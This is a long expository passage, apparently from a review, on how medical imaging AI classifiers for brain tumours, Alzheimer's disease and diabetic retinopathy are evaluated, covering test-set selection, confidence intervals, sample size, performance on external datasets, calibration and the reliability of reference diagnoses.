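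This does not prove that the six networks are equally good. Another test that compares all six at once found a difference somewhere among them (p = 0.015), and most of the pairs differed significantly on images from a different collection. The internal test set was too small, or too similar to the training data, to rank them.

Training settings can also matter as much as the design of the network. Asare retrained ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny at a higher resolution, then changed only the number of images per training step and how he scaled their brightness. Accuracy fell from 95.88 to 94.19 per cent, a larger difference than that between the best and worst of his six main networks. If researchers tune their own network carefully but run its rivals with standard settings, any difference in accuracy may therefore come from the settings rather than the design.

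Islam and colleagues report 94.49 per cent accuracy for their chosen network and 86.19 per cent for the best alternative, without confidence intervals. These two figures may not be comparable. The lower one would mean 109.5 correct answers out of 127 people, which is impossible, so it must be an average of several runs or come from a different test set.

### Fitting and choosing on the test set

Developers often combine several networks. In stacking, a simple model learns how much weight to give each network's probabilities. Asare fitted such a model on his validation images, and it reached 95.75 per cent on the test set, which was not significantly better than the best single network.

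He then fitted the same kind of model on parts of the test set, using five-fold cross-validation, and accuracy rose to 97.5 per cent. The combined model was right on 42 images that the best single network got wrong, and wrong on 11 that the network got right. The difference was highly significant.

No image was used to fit the model that classified it, and Asare kept known patients and verified duplicates together. But the gain does not carry over to clinical use, because the combined model learned from labelled test images how to adjust for the different mix of sources in the test folder. A hospital would have no such labels for its future patients.

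Choosing the best of many networks by their scores on the same test set also inflates the result, even if none of them was fitted to that set. Suppose 50 teams each test a network with a true accuracy of 90 per cent on the same 100 images. Each network has a 2.4 per cent chance of scoring 96 per cent or more. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 70 per cent. An ordinary confidence interval around the best score does not correct for this, because it assumes that the network was chosen before the test.

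Real networks tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. All six of Asare's networks misclassified the same 52 test images. But for years, researchers have tried to beat earlier scores on the same public test folders of brain tumour images. Splitting by patient and removing duplicates do not prevent this kind of selection. Developers can avoid it by choosing the network on validation data and using the test images once.

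### A problem older than deep learning

*Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) described the same weaknesses in brain imaging, at a time when most classifiers were simpler. The median size of the 642 studies it covered was 89 cases. In an earlier experiment on real brain data, Varoquaux and his colleagues found that cross-validation accuracy differed from accuracy on separate data by 10 points or more, in either direction, about one time in ten. With 100 independent cases and a true accuracy of 75 per cent, chance alone gives a range of about 7 points either way.

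Many papers report the spread of scores across cross-validation folds as their margin of error. Varoquaux showed that this margin is too small, because the models share most of their training data and so their scores are not independent. In his simulations, margins calculated this way were at best 0.7 times as wide as they should have been.

He also tested how much a researcher could gain by trying different methods. He took recordings of brain activity from a person looking at faces and places, and swapped the labels in half of the sessions so that no method should exceed 50 per cent accuracy. He ran almost 50 standard variants of the analysis. The best variant scored 52 per cent with all 12 sessions, but 71 per cent with only four. A researcher who reported only that variant would have had a convincing result from labels with no usable signal.

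Among the studies Varoquaux collected, small ones tended to report higher accuracies than large ones. Selective publication of lucky results would produce this pattern. He notes that larger studies also have more varied patients and scanners, which could make the task harder.

### Missing intervals and doubtful improvements

Reporting had improved little by 2023. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence intervals uncovered*, examined all 221 papers on segmentation (outlining organs or tumours in scans) from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image computing. More than half gave no measure of variability, and only one gave confidence intervals. The team reconstructed the missing intervals for 77 papers. The typical interval was 0.03 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best method typically led the runner-up by 0.01.

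A second study, *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025), included 126 classification papers from the same conference. More than 80 per cent of all papers in the study claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13 per cent of the classification papers used a significance test. The median test set had 500 images, and the median gain in accuracy was one percentage point.

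The team estimated the probability that each winning method was no better than the runner-up. This probability was above 5 per cent in 86 per cent of the classification papers and above 30 per cent in 58 per cent of them. The calculation depends on how often two methods are right on the same images, which papers do not report, so the team took typical values from other data. Their conclusion held with lower or higher values. They estimate that showing a one-point gain requires a test set at least eight times the median size, or about 4,000 images.

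The McNemar test gives a simple check on this. A gain of one percentage point on 500 images is five images, and in the most favourable case the new method corrects five errors and makes no new ones. If the two methods were equally accurate, each of those five images would be equally likely to favour either method, and the chance of all five favouring the same one would be 2 × 0.5⁵, or 6.25 per cent. A one-point gain on 500 images can therefore never be significant at the 5 per cent level with the exact test. The two brain tumour networks that Abbas and colleagues compared differ by a single image, which is much further from significance.

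### How many cases a study needs

Researchers can work backwards from the precision they want. To measure sensitivity to within a margin *d* on each side, they set *d* equal to 1.96 standard errors and solve for the number of diseased cases:

diseased cases = 1.96² × *s*(1 − *s*) / *d*²

where *s* is the sensitivity they expect. Only diseased cases count, so the total also depends on how common the disease is. The table assumes an expected sensitivity of 90 per cent and one image per person, with disease in 5 per cent of the people tested.

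| Margin on each side (points) | Diseased cases needed | People needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | 700 |
| 5 | 139 | 2,780 |
| 3 | 385 | 7,700 |
| 2 | 865 | 17,300 |

Halving the margin requires four times as many people. In the earlier example of 1,000 people with diabetes, sensitivity and specificity were both 90 per cent. The Wilson interval is 79 to 96 per cent for sensitivity, calculated from only 50 diseased people, but 88 to 92 per cent for specificity. A study with many people without the disease can still give an imprecise estimate of how often disease is missed.

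If each person supplies *m* images with correlation *r*, the number of images must be multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. For two eyes per person and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1.5, so a margin of 5 points needs 209 diseased eyes instead of 139. The formula also depends on a good guess for the sensitivity, *s*. A team that expects 98 per cent sensitivity and wants a margin of 2 points would plan for 189 diseased cases. If the true sensitivity turned out to be 90 per cent, the margin would be more than 4 points.

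## How well do classifiers work on a dataset from elsewhere?

A confidence interval accounts for chance differences between sets of test patients, but only if later patients come from the same hospitals and scanners. When classifiers are tested on a dataset from elsewhere, the published loss of accuracy ranges from almost nothing to more than 30 percentage points, depending on how the two datasets differ and how independent they are.

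### How two datasets can differ

In *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection*, Huang, Su and colleagues (2026) distinguish changes in the images (covariate shift), in how common each diagnosis is (label shift) and in how images relate to diagnoses (concept shift), for example because doctors use different criteria.

Retinal photographs are prone to covariate shift because the same eye can look different when photographed with two clinics' cameras. Training on photographs from one camera doesn't teach a network to ignore these differences, so it may treat them as signs of disease.

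Label shift affects brain tumour classifiers. Gliomas are 25 per cent of the Nickparvar test images but 51 per cent of the external images that Asare used. Overall accuracy is the sum, over all classes, of

share of the images in the class × share of that class recognised

A network that correctly classifies 84 per cent of gliomas and 99 per cent of everything else is 95.3 per cent accurate on the first mix, where about a quarter of the images are gliomas, and 91.4 per cent accurate on the second, where about half are. Its accuracy on each class is the same in both.

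Alzheimer's disease gives a clear example of concept shift. In *Leakage-Controlled Multimodal Learning for Diagnosis and Progression Prediction in Alzheimer's Disease Research*, Otapo, Khodabandelou and colleagues (2026) trained a model on three cohorts with different labelling rules. In ADNI, they compared people with dementia to people with normal cognition and left out those with mild cognitive impairment. OASIS-2 uses a dementia rating in which 0 means none, 0.5 very mild and 1 mild, and they counted 0.5 as negative. Someone with slight memory loss and a slightly shrunken brain could therefore be absent from the ADNI data but a negative case in OASIS-2.

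Most external tests involve more than one of these changes, and a single accuracy figure cannot separate them.

### Brain tumours: three tests with different results

Asare tested his six networks on BDNeuro-MRI without further training. After he removed the 71.8 per cent of images that duplicated his Nickparvar data, 1,675 were left.

| Network | Validation accuracy (per cent) | Internal test (per cent) | External test (per cent) |
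|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 98.4 | 95.3 | 95.0 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 98.4 | 95.0 | 93.1 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 99.1 | 95.6 | 93.0 |
| DINOv2-L | 98.5 | 94.8 | 92.7 |
| Swin-V2-S | 98.6 | 94.5 | 86.0 |
| MedSigLIP-448 | 99.4 | 95.4 | 77.6 |

No two networks differed significantly on the internal test, but 12 of the 15 pairs did on the external images. MedSigLIP-448, pretrained on medical images paired with text, had the highest validation accuracy but came last on the external images. ViT-L/16, a vision transformer pretrained on everyday photographs, came first although it tied for the lowest validation accuracy. A developer who chose the network with the best validation score, as is usual, would have picked the worst one for the external images.

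According to Asare's published figures, MedSigLIP-448 classified about 324 of the 1,453 tumour images as healthy, and these made up most of its 375 errors. Its average AUC was still 0.98, so it ranked the images well, but its probabilities for "no tumour" were too high. Most of Swin-V2-S's errors were also tumour images classified as healthy.

ViT-L/16's accuracy fell only 0.3 points, to 95.0 per cent, on the external dataset, but this is weak evidence that it copes well with new data. The external dataset has a higher share of gliomas, which would have lowered accuracy to 91.3 per cent if the model had recognised each class as often as in the internal test. It did better because it recognised 94.2 per cent of the external gliomas, compared with 84.0 per cent of the internal ones. The external gliomas were therefore easier, perhaps because some of the internal ones have wrong labels.

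Asare calls his experiment a partially independent test. His search for duplicates could also have missed mirrored or rotated copies. A stricter filter, which left 1,485 images, lowered the accuracies by a further 0.3 to 0.9 points.

Gupta and Gupta found much larger drops in accuracy. They first measured accuracy by five-fold cross-validation on their four merged collections, then retrained the networks without the largest collection, Lakshan, and tested them on that collection.

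| Network | Cross-validation accuracy (per cent) | Accuracy on the held-out collection (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNetV2 | 98.4 | 66.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 98.2 | 78.4 |
| Xception | 97.4 | 76.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 95.2 | 71.7 |
| Small network built from scratch | 89.5 | 65.3 |
| The same kind of network with an attention layer | 80.7 | 56.5 |

Gupta and Gupta's cross-validation scores are probably too high. They grouped similar images to keep them on one side of each split, but the groups contained an average of only 1.014 images, so the split was close to a random split by image. Many patients in Figshare, one of the four collections, probably had slices in both the training and test parts.

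Vangala and colleagues found a much smaller drop in accuracy. They trained nine types of network on the Nickparvar collection and tested them on the 559 SARTAJ images not in that collection. Balanced accuracy fell by an average of 3.0 points, with changes ranging from a loss of 9.8 points for a small network built from scratch to a gain of 6.2 points for ResNet-18. ConvNeXt-T, the best network on the internal test, fell from 95.0 to 89.1 per cent.

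### Why the results disagree

The three external collections were not equally independent of the Nickparvar collection. SARTAJ is one of its sources, so the 559 images left over probably come from the same hospitals and scanners, and some may show the same patients. A small drop in accuracy on them is therefore weak evidence of how a network would perform at an unfamiliar hospital.

Holding out Lakshan also removed about 72 per cent of the images available for training, because it supplied 35,500 of the 49,196 that Gupta and Gupta listed before removing duplicates. It changed the mix of classes too. Of the 13,696 images left, 3,064 came from Figshare, which has no healthy brains, and 9,832 from a collection focused on glioma. Some of the fall of 20 to 32 points must therefore reflect smaller and less balanced training data. The team could have measured this by also training on 13,696 Lakshan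 images and testing on the rest of that collection, but did not.

Gupta and Gupta did not alter their training images in these experiments. Asare flipped and rotated theirs and varied the brightness and contrast at random, as did Vangala and colleagues. Such changes train a network to ignore some of the differences between scanners and file formats. This difference may explain part of the gap between the studies, although none of them tested the effect directly.

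Label errors can make a network look worse than it is. If 5 per cent of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect classifier scores 95 per cent. SARTAJ's glioma labels are in doubt. Asare's networks scored 80.2 to 85.5 per cent on the internal test images he traced to SARTAJ, compared with at least 98.4 per cent on those from Figshare. Some of the 3-point loss that Vangala and colleagues measured may therefore come from bad labels.

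Random variation in training affects scores more on external data than on internal data. Vangala and colleagues trained each network three times from different random starting points. For Swin-T and EfficientNet-B0, the standard deviation of the scores was less than half a point on the Nickparvar test folder but more than 7 points on SARTAJ. Asare trained each network only once, so a second run might change his external ranking. His significance tests account only for the choice of test images.

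Classifiers trained on very few images do especially poorly on other datasets. Vangala and colleagues trained six networks to detect tumours using the 253-image Navoneel collection. Their balanced accuracy averaged 74.5 per cent on held-out Navoneel images, 67.3 per cent on the Nickparvar test folder and 56.5 per cent on the remaining SARTAJ images. The small network built from scratch scored 65.0 per cent on the held-out Navoneel images but 29.4 per cent on the Nickparvar images. That is worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so some feature it had learned as a sign of a tumour was more common in the healthy Nickparvar images.

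### Alzheimer's disease: the cohort matters

Alzheimer's researchers have tested classifiers across cohorts more often, because several large studies share their data. In *Cross-cohort generalizability of deep and conventional machine learning* (2021), Bron, Klein and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a support vector machine on ADNI scans and tested both on patients from Dutch memory clinics. The clinics' comparison group was people who worried about their memory but had no measurable impairment. For recognising Alzheimer's disease, the network's AUC fell from 0.93 in ADNI to 0.88 in the clinics, and the support vector machine's fell from 0.94 to 0.90. Predicting which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop dementia was harder. The network's AUC was 0.74 in ADNI and 0.70 in the clinics, and the support vector machine's was 0.76 and 0.67.

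A more recent test gave very different results for two cohorts. Schneuwly Diaz, Baghirova and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction*, trained seven types of model on ADNI. The inputs were the thickness of the brain's outer layer, age, education, a genetic risk factor and, where available, spinal fluid tests. They then tested the models, unchanged, on an Australian cohort, AIBL, and an American one, OASIS-3.

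Classifiers distinguished Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.94 on held-out ADNI participants and 0.90 to 0.92 on AIBL, but only 0.69 to 0.72 on OASIS-3. Performance also fell on the harder tasks.

| Task | AUC on ADNI | AUC on OASIS-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease or normal cognition | 0.913 to 0.935 | 0.689 to 0.719 |
| Any impairment or normal cognition | 0.748 to 0.802 | 0.639 to 0.700 |
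| Mild cognitive impairment, within a three-way diagnosis | 0.547 to 0.654 | 0.361 to 0.441 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that people with mild cognitive impairment usually got a lower score for that diagnosis than people without it. OASIS-3 had only 49 such cases, so the estimates are imprecise, but all the models had the same difficulty.

Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues suggest that AIBL was easier because it recruits and assesses people much as ADNI does, while OASIS-3 concentrates on people without symptoms and so has fewer patients. Having fewer patients cannot explain the lower AUC, because AUC measures how often a classifier scores a patient above a healthy person, which does not depend on how common the disease is. More likely causes are milder disease among the patients, early brain changes among the healthy volunteers, or differences in scanning and diagnosis.

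A classifier can also miss a larger share of patients on a new dataset even when its AUC is stable. The team's own model, NITROGEN, kept a high AUC on AIBL, but its sensitivity at the usual threshold fell from 83.2 to 69.7 per cent. It still ranked people well, but a larger share of patients scored below the threshold, which had suited ADNI.

Otapo and colleagues found a similar fall on OASIS-3 after taking unusual care to prevent leakage. They kept all visits by one person together, left memory tests out of the diagnosis model's inputs, and checked that deleting later visits changed no predictions. They also compared sex, education, handedness, age and head size, and removed 135 people from OASIS-3 who might have taken part in OASIS-2. The AUC for diagnosis fell from 0.935 in cross-validation to 0.763 on 1,995 OASIS-3 visits, where a plain logistic regression reached 0.787.

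This result provides little evidence about networks that use scans directly. Only 219 of the 2,649 people in the training cohorts had raw scans, and removing those scans changed the internal AUC by just 0.002. Removing the clinical inputs, which include brain volumes already measured from scans, lowered the AUC to 0.664.

The team also predicted who would get worse. Among people with mild cognitive impairment or a dementia rating of 0.5, the AUC for progression within three years was 0.884 in cross-validation. On OASIS-3, the AUC was 0.733 for progression by the next visit, so the two figures measure different things.

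### Retinal photographs: a failed replication

Google's 2016 classifier for diabetic retinopathy is the best-known early success in this field. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues described it in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. They trained it on 128,175 photographs, each graded by three to seven eye doctors, and reported an AUC of 0.99 for referable disease on two separate test sets, including Messidor-2, a public French collection.

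In a 2019 PLOS ONE paper, Voets, Møllersen and Bongo tried to reproduce Google's classifier. Google had not released its code, and the team used a public set of photographs with a single grade each. Their network's AUC was 0.95 on held-out photographs from the same source and 0.85 on Messidor-2.

Voets and colleagues had fewer images and less reliable grades than Google, and they had to guess some of the training settings, so their lower result does not disprove Google's. It does show that following a published description is not enough to reproduce a classifier's performance on new data, and that the external score can fall far more than the internal one.

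Later work has tried to solve the problem with foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many images so that others can adapt them to different tasks. Zhou, Chia and colleagues (2023), in *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images*, pretrained a network called RETFound to fill in hidden parts of 1.6 million retinal images without diagnoses. They then fine-tuned it to grade diabetic retinopathy on one public collection and tested it on others. RETFound did better than networks pretrained on everyday photographs, but its AUC was still clearly lower on the other collections than on the fine-tuning collection.

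### Pooling data and harmonising images

The most direct way to make a classifier work better at other hospitals is to train it on data from several, so that features peculiar to one are less useful. Developers need labelled images from each hospital, diagnoses defined the same way everywhere, and both healthy and diseased people at every site. If some sites supply only healthy or only diseased people, the classifier can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease.

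Training on pooled data does not guarantee good results, even at the hospitals that contributed. Otapo and colleagues combined three cohorts, but ADNI supplied 92 per cent of the people. The overall AUC was 0.935, but it was 0.947 on ADNI, 0.629 on OASIS-2 and 0.424 on MIRIAD, a cohort of 69 people. They added a training penalty aimed at the cohorts and patient groups with the most errors, but it made little difference. The lowest AUC for any patient group was 0.819 with the penalty and 0.828 without it. They did not train a version on ADNI alone, so the gain from pooling is unknown.

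Intensity harmonisation tries to remove differences between scanners from the images or from measurements taken from them. A simple version rescales each measurement:

adjusted value = common average + common spread × (value − site average) / site spread

If a scanner gives hippocampus volumes with an average of 3.2 and a spread of 0.4, and the figures across all scanners are 3.4 and 0.5, rescaling changes a volume of 3.0 on that scanner to 3.15. Rescaling requires a reasonable number of scans from every site, including the new one. It can also erase signs of disease, since a memory clinic's average hippocampus volume may be low because of its patients rather than its scanner. More careful methods, such as ComBat, estimate the effects of age and diagnosis separately and keep them.

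In two studies, accuracy or AUC fell sharply on external data even though the researchers had standardised image brightness. Gupta and Gupta adjusted the contrast and brightness of every image, and Otapo and colleagues scaled each scan by the brightness of its own brain region. Neither team compared results with and without the adjustment, so it may have prevented an even larger fall.

### Domain adaptation

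Domain adaptation uses images from the new hospital during training. In a common form, the developer trains a second network to guess which hospital an image came from, using the features that the diagnostic network has extracted. The diagnostic network then has to diagnose correctly while making that guess as hard as possible:

total penalty = diagnosis penalty − λ × penalty for the hospital guess

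A larger λ puts more weight on hiding which hospital an image came from. The new hospital needs to supply images but not diagnoses, although some versions also use a few labelled cases.

Matching the distribution of features between two hospitals can fail if the disease is much more common at one of them. If the match were exact, the classifier would flag the same share of patients at each. Suppose half the patients at the first hospital are ill and a tenth at the second. A classifier that flags half the patients at both will be wrong about at least 40 per cent of those at the second.

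Domain generalisation has the harder aim of training a model that works at hospitals whose images the developers have never used. It suits products sold to many clinics. It usually requires training data from several sources.

Huang and colleagues reviewed 83 studies of the two approaches, mostly for detecting Alzheimer's disease. They describe the improvements as encouraging, but list insufficient external validation among the main weaknesses. Most studies tested whether a model worked with different scanners or recording equipment, and a smaller number tested it at other sites. Few examined other populations, changes over time or differences in how clinics work. A gain on a new scanner is therefore not evidence that a model will work on a different mix of patients.

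### Broad pretraining

Pretraining on a large and varied set of images needs no data from the new hospital, and someone else has usually already done it.

In Gupta and Gupta's experiment, the three networks pretrained on everyday photographs did best on the held-out collection. ShuffleNetV2, which they describe as trained from scratch, had done best in cross-validation but scored 5.5 points below the weakest of the three there. This supports pretraining, although the networks also differed in design.

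Medical pretraining does not guarantee better results on external images. MedSigLIP-448, which was pretrained on medical images, did worst of Asare's networks on them, and DINOv2-L, a foundation model pretrained on 142 million unlabelled images, was 0.4 points behind the much smaller ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny. Asare suggests that MedSigLIP-448 retained more information about where an image came from, since its features separated Figshare from SARTAJ tumours better than those of his other networks, though he does not regard this as proof.

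Developers can also use a foundation model as a feature extractor, leaving all its weights unchanged and training only a small classifier on its output, as Asare did in his masking experiments. This takes far less computing and leaves fewer weights that could overfit a small dataset. In Asare's internal test, keeping the weights unchanged reduced performance modestly for the foundation models and more for the small network.

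| Network | Frozen features (per cent accuracy) | All layers retrained (per cent accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| MedSigLIP-448 | 93.8 | 95.4 |
| DINOv2-L | 93.0 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 91.5 | 95.0 |

Frozen features might transfer better because training cannot add new shortcuts to them, but the small classifier can still use any shortcut they already contain. Asare did not test the frozen versions on BDNeuro-MRI.

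Averaging the probabilities of several networks gave some protection against a loss of accuracy on data from elsewhere. The unweighted average of Asare's six networks was 95.0 per cent accurate on the external images, the same as the best single network, and its balanced accuracy was slightly higher (95.9 against 95.2 per cent). When he instead weighted the networks using validation data, MedSigLIP-448 received 71 per cent of the total weight, and accuracy fell to 78.3 per cent.

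### Correcting the probabilities

If a model still ranks patients well, a hospital may only need to adjust the model's probabilities or threshold. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a single number before the softmax step, which makes the model more or less confident without changing how it ranks patients in a two-way diagnosis. Otapo and colleagues fitted this number on their training cohorts and applied it to OASIS-3, where it reduced the calibration error for diagnosis from 19.7 to 5.2 points, but the AUC was still only 0.763.

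The confidence correction does not always work on images from another dataset. Asare fitted it on validation images that the networks classified almost perfectly, which made the networks more confident. After the correction, MedSigLIP-448 had a calibration error of 20.5 points on the external images.

If only the frequency of each diagnosis differs from the training data, a hospital can correct for it. It multiplies the probability of each diagnosis by the new frequency, divides by the frequency in training, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased people gives a patient an 80 per cent probability of disease. In a clinic where 5 per cent of patients have the disease, the results before rescaling are 0.08 for disease and 0.38 for health, so the corrected probability is 17 per cent. Asare used this method to estimate how his networks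 would perform if 10 or 25 per cent of scans showed a tumour. The method assumes that scans of each class look the same as they did in training, so it cannot correct for a new scanner or for doctors who diagnose by different criteria.

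## How does a benchmark differ from a diagnosis in the clinic?

A classifier could be of little use in new hospitals even if it kept its accuracy at every one. A benchmark supplies selected images, a short list of possible answers and one accepted label per image. Doctors see patients with any disease, often cannot be certain of the diagnosis, and must weigh the harm of a missed case against the harm of a false alarm.

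### Selected images and whole patients

Every slice in the Figshare collection comes with an outline of a tumour that someone had already found. A radiologist receives a whole examination, usually with several types of MRI image, and has to find any abnormality first. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 99 per cent of healthy slices as healthy, and a healthy person's examination has 100 slices. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Errors on neighbouring slices tend to occur together, so the real figure would be lower, but specificity per patient could still be far below 99 per cent.

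Radiologists also see conditions that the benchmark leaves out, such as strokes, infections, metastases (tumours that have spread from a cancer elsewhere in the body) and brains altered by surgery or radiotherapy. A four-class network's probabilities always add up to 100 per cent, so it has no way to indicate that a scan shows something else. It might label a metastasis as a glioma, or a stroke as "no tumour", which is true but harmful if it delays treatment. Neither error can lower a score on the Nickparvar collection, which has no class for these patients.

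Alzheimer's benchmarks usually compare people with clear dementia to healthy volunteers. Patients at a memory clinic already have symptoms, and their doctor needs to know the cause. *AI-based differential diagnosis of dementia etiologies on multimodal data* (Xue, Kowshik and colleagues, 2024) describes a model for this harder task. The model uses scans, medical history, cognitive tests and other data to estimate a separate probability for each of ten causes of dementia, so it can identify more than one cause in the same patient.

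The model's AUC was 0.96 across the ten causes, but averaged 0.78 for patients with two causes at once. The higher figure pools every combination of patient and cause. Rare causes, such as prion disease, probably raise it, because a model can safely give them a low probability for almost everyone. Mixed cases matter for treatment because vascular disease can increase the risks of drugs that remove amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease.

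Even a network that only has to tell two dementias apart can be less accurate on new data. *Frontotemporal dementia*, a 2025 review, describes a network by Nguyen and colleagues that distinguished Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia, which often affects behaviour or language first. The network's accuracy was 94.6 per cent on the developers' data and 86.1 per cent on an external dataset.

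Datasets built from hospital records can also leave out difficult patients. *Differential dementia detection from multimodal brain images in a real‐world dataset* (Leming and Im, 2025) used routine brain scans from Boston hospitals but excluded patients with a head injury or a malignant tumour. This removed 26 per cent of patients from the training data (3,857 of 14,872) and 37 per cent from the test data (3,917 of 10,579). Both conditions can cause dementia, and Xue and colleagues include them among their ten causes.

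Retinal benchmarks are closer to clinical practice. In both a benchmark and a screening programme, the task is largely to decide whether a photograph shows referable retinopathy, although a screening programme must also deal with photographs too blurred to grade.

### Who decides the true diagnosis

The reference standard is the method used to establish the true diagnosis. The three diseases differ in how good the best available standard is and in what most datasets use instead.

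| Disease | Strongest standard | Common substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour | A pathologist's examination of tissue | A reading of the scan, or a label copied from another collection |
| Alzheimer's disease | Autopsy | Clinical diagnosis, sometimes supported by an amyloid scan |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Agreement among several specialists after discussion | A grade from one person, or a majority vote |

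**Brain tumours.** If the label comes from a radiologist's reading of the scan, accuracy measures agreement with that radiologist, so the test cannot show that a network is better than the radiologist. A tissue diagnosis is independent of that reading, but it is available only for patients who had an operation or a biopsy. The Kaggle collections have no patient identifiers, so nobody can check a doubtful label against the patient's records.

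Only 0.2 per cent of Asare's near-duplicate pairs had conflicting labels, but this is a poor guide to how many labels are wrong. People who copy an image usually copy its label too, so a wrong label tends to appear on both copies and creates no conflict. Nickparvar's warning about the SARTAJ gliomas concerns a whole class of images, and a search for conflicting pairs could easily miss a problem of that kind.

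**Alzheimer's disease.** Several studies have compared doctors' diagnoses with what pathologists later found in the brain. *Accuracy of clinical diagnosis in neurodegenerative diseases* (Vöglein, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) covers 455 people in a Munich brain bank, all with a neurodegenerative disease. *Neuropathological diagnoses and clinical correlates in older adults in Brazil* covers 287 people with dementia. *On gaps of clinical diagnosis of dementia subtypes* analyses 1,920 people by stage of disease, and the table gives its result for mild dementia.

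| Clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, judged by autopsy | People | Sensitivity (per cent) | Specificity (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | 455 | 77 | 90 |
| Brazil | 287 | 83 | 47 |
| *On gaps of clinical diagnosis*, mild dementia | 1,368 | 86 | 37 |

The specificities differ so much partly because the studies compared Alzheimer's disease with different conditions. The Munich group included many people with Huntington's disease and other movement disorders, which doctors are less likely to mistake for Alzheimer's disease.

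The measured reliability of clinical diagnosis also depends on how mixed cases are counted. In the mild dementia group, doctors had diagnosed Alzheimer's disease alone in 996 people. Autopsy found only Alzheimer's disease in 507 of them and both Alzheimer's and Lewy body disease, another common cause of dementia, in 371. *On gaps of clinical diagnosis* counts the mixed cases as errors. Counting them as correct would raise the share of right diagnoses from 51 to 88 per cent and the specificity from 37 to 63 per cent.

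Doctors often miss a patient's second disease. According to *Towards optimizing the diagnosis of Lewy body dementia*, 1,020 people in a large American autopsy series had Lewy bodies in the brain's outer layer. During life, doctors had diagnosed Lewy body dementia in 41 per cent of them, and Alzheimer's disease but not Lewy body dementia in 47 per cent.

A network trained on clinical diagnoses learns these errors too. If it matched every diagnosis in the Munich study, its reported accuracy would be 100 per cent, but only 391 of its 455 answers, or 86 per cent, would agree with the autopsy on whether the person had Alzheimer's disease. Even the 86 per cent overstates the doctors' accuracy, because Vöglein and colleagues counted a patient as correctly diagnosed if any of several successive diagnoses was right.

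Newer tests should produce better labels. *Alzheimer's disease*, a 2026 review, puts the older clinical criteria at about 81 per cent sensitivity and 73 per cent specificity, and reports that spinal fluid tests, blood tests and positron emission tomography (PET) now allow much greater specificity. An amyloid PET scan, which uses a radioactive tracer that binds to the protein amyloid, can show whether amyloid is present but not whether another disease is also causing symptoms. The Munich autopsies ended in 2017, before these tests were widely used, so doctors' diagnoses may now be more accurate.

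Labels from hospital records are weaker. Leming and Im counted patients as having dementia if their records contained a diagnosis code for a neurodegenerative disease or a past prescription for one of four memory drugs. They acknowledge that this label is less reliable than their codes for specific diseases.

**Diabetic retinopathy.** Graders often disagree about the same photograph. Researchers measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

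kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each call 10 per cent of photographs referable and agree on 92 per cent. They would agree on 82 per cent by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.56. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, cite kappas from 0.40 to 0.65 in earlier studies of retinopathy grading.

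Three retinal specialists graded 1,958 photographs separately, then discussed each disagreement until they reached a consensus. Compared with that consensus, each specialist alone detected only 74 to 82 per cent of the cases of moderate or worse disease, with a specificity of about 99 per cent. A majority vote of the three detected 88 per cent. These figures may overstate the specialists' accuracy, since they helped to form the consensus.

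Three general ophthalmologists also graded the same photographs. When their majority vote differed from the consensus, the most common reasons were missed microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), at 36 per cent, and marks that were not disease, such as those left by dust on the lens, at 20 per cent. Another 16 per cent were disagreements over whether a red dot was a microaneurysm or a small bleed, which can decide whether the disease counts as mild or moderate, and so whether the patient needs a referral.

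The reference standard also affects which improvements a developer notices. When Krause and colleagues gave their network sharper images, its AUC for detecting any retinopathy rose from 0.952 to 0.984 measured against the consensus, but by less than 0.01 against the majority vote, a noisier standard that hid most of the gain.

Careful grading is expensive, so large studies sometimes apply it to only some of the images. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), a study in a national screening programme, had pairs of specialists grade photographs and regrade any they disagreed on. If they still disagreed after three rounds, a senior specialist decided. For swelling of the macula, the specialists graded every photograph on which the programme's graders and the algorithm disagreed, but only 5 per cent of the rest. If the graders and the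 algorithm made the same mistake on a photograph, the specialists would usually not see it.

Some labels are proxies for the disease. Doctors usually need OCT or three-dimensional photographs to diagnose macular swelling properly. Krause and colleagues used hard exudates, yellowish deposits visible in an ordinary photograph, as a proxy. A network can predict the deposits perfectly and still miss swelling that occurs without them.

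### When the label is also an input

ADNI defined its diagnostic groups partly by scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a 30-point test of memory and thinking, and the Clinical Dementia Rating. If clinicians diagnosed dementia solely by an MMSE score below 24, a program given the score could apply the same cut-off and match every diagnosis without using a scan. Epidemiologists call this incorporation bias.

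Real diagnoses also involve judgement, so the effect is partial. Nicolae and Mocanu rate the risk from each type of ADNI data by how closely it is tied to the label. The risk is high for cognitive tests, medium for spinal fluid proteins and PET measurements, and low for brain volumes, age and genetic risk. Adding brain volumes to the images raised accuracy on their three-way task to 73.0 per cent, a gain about half as large as the one from cognitive scores. The gain from volumes is better evidence of what MRI can contribute, although the test set had only 63 scans.

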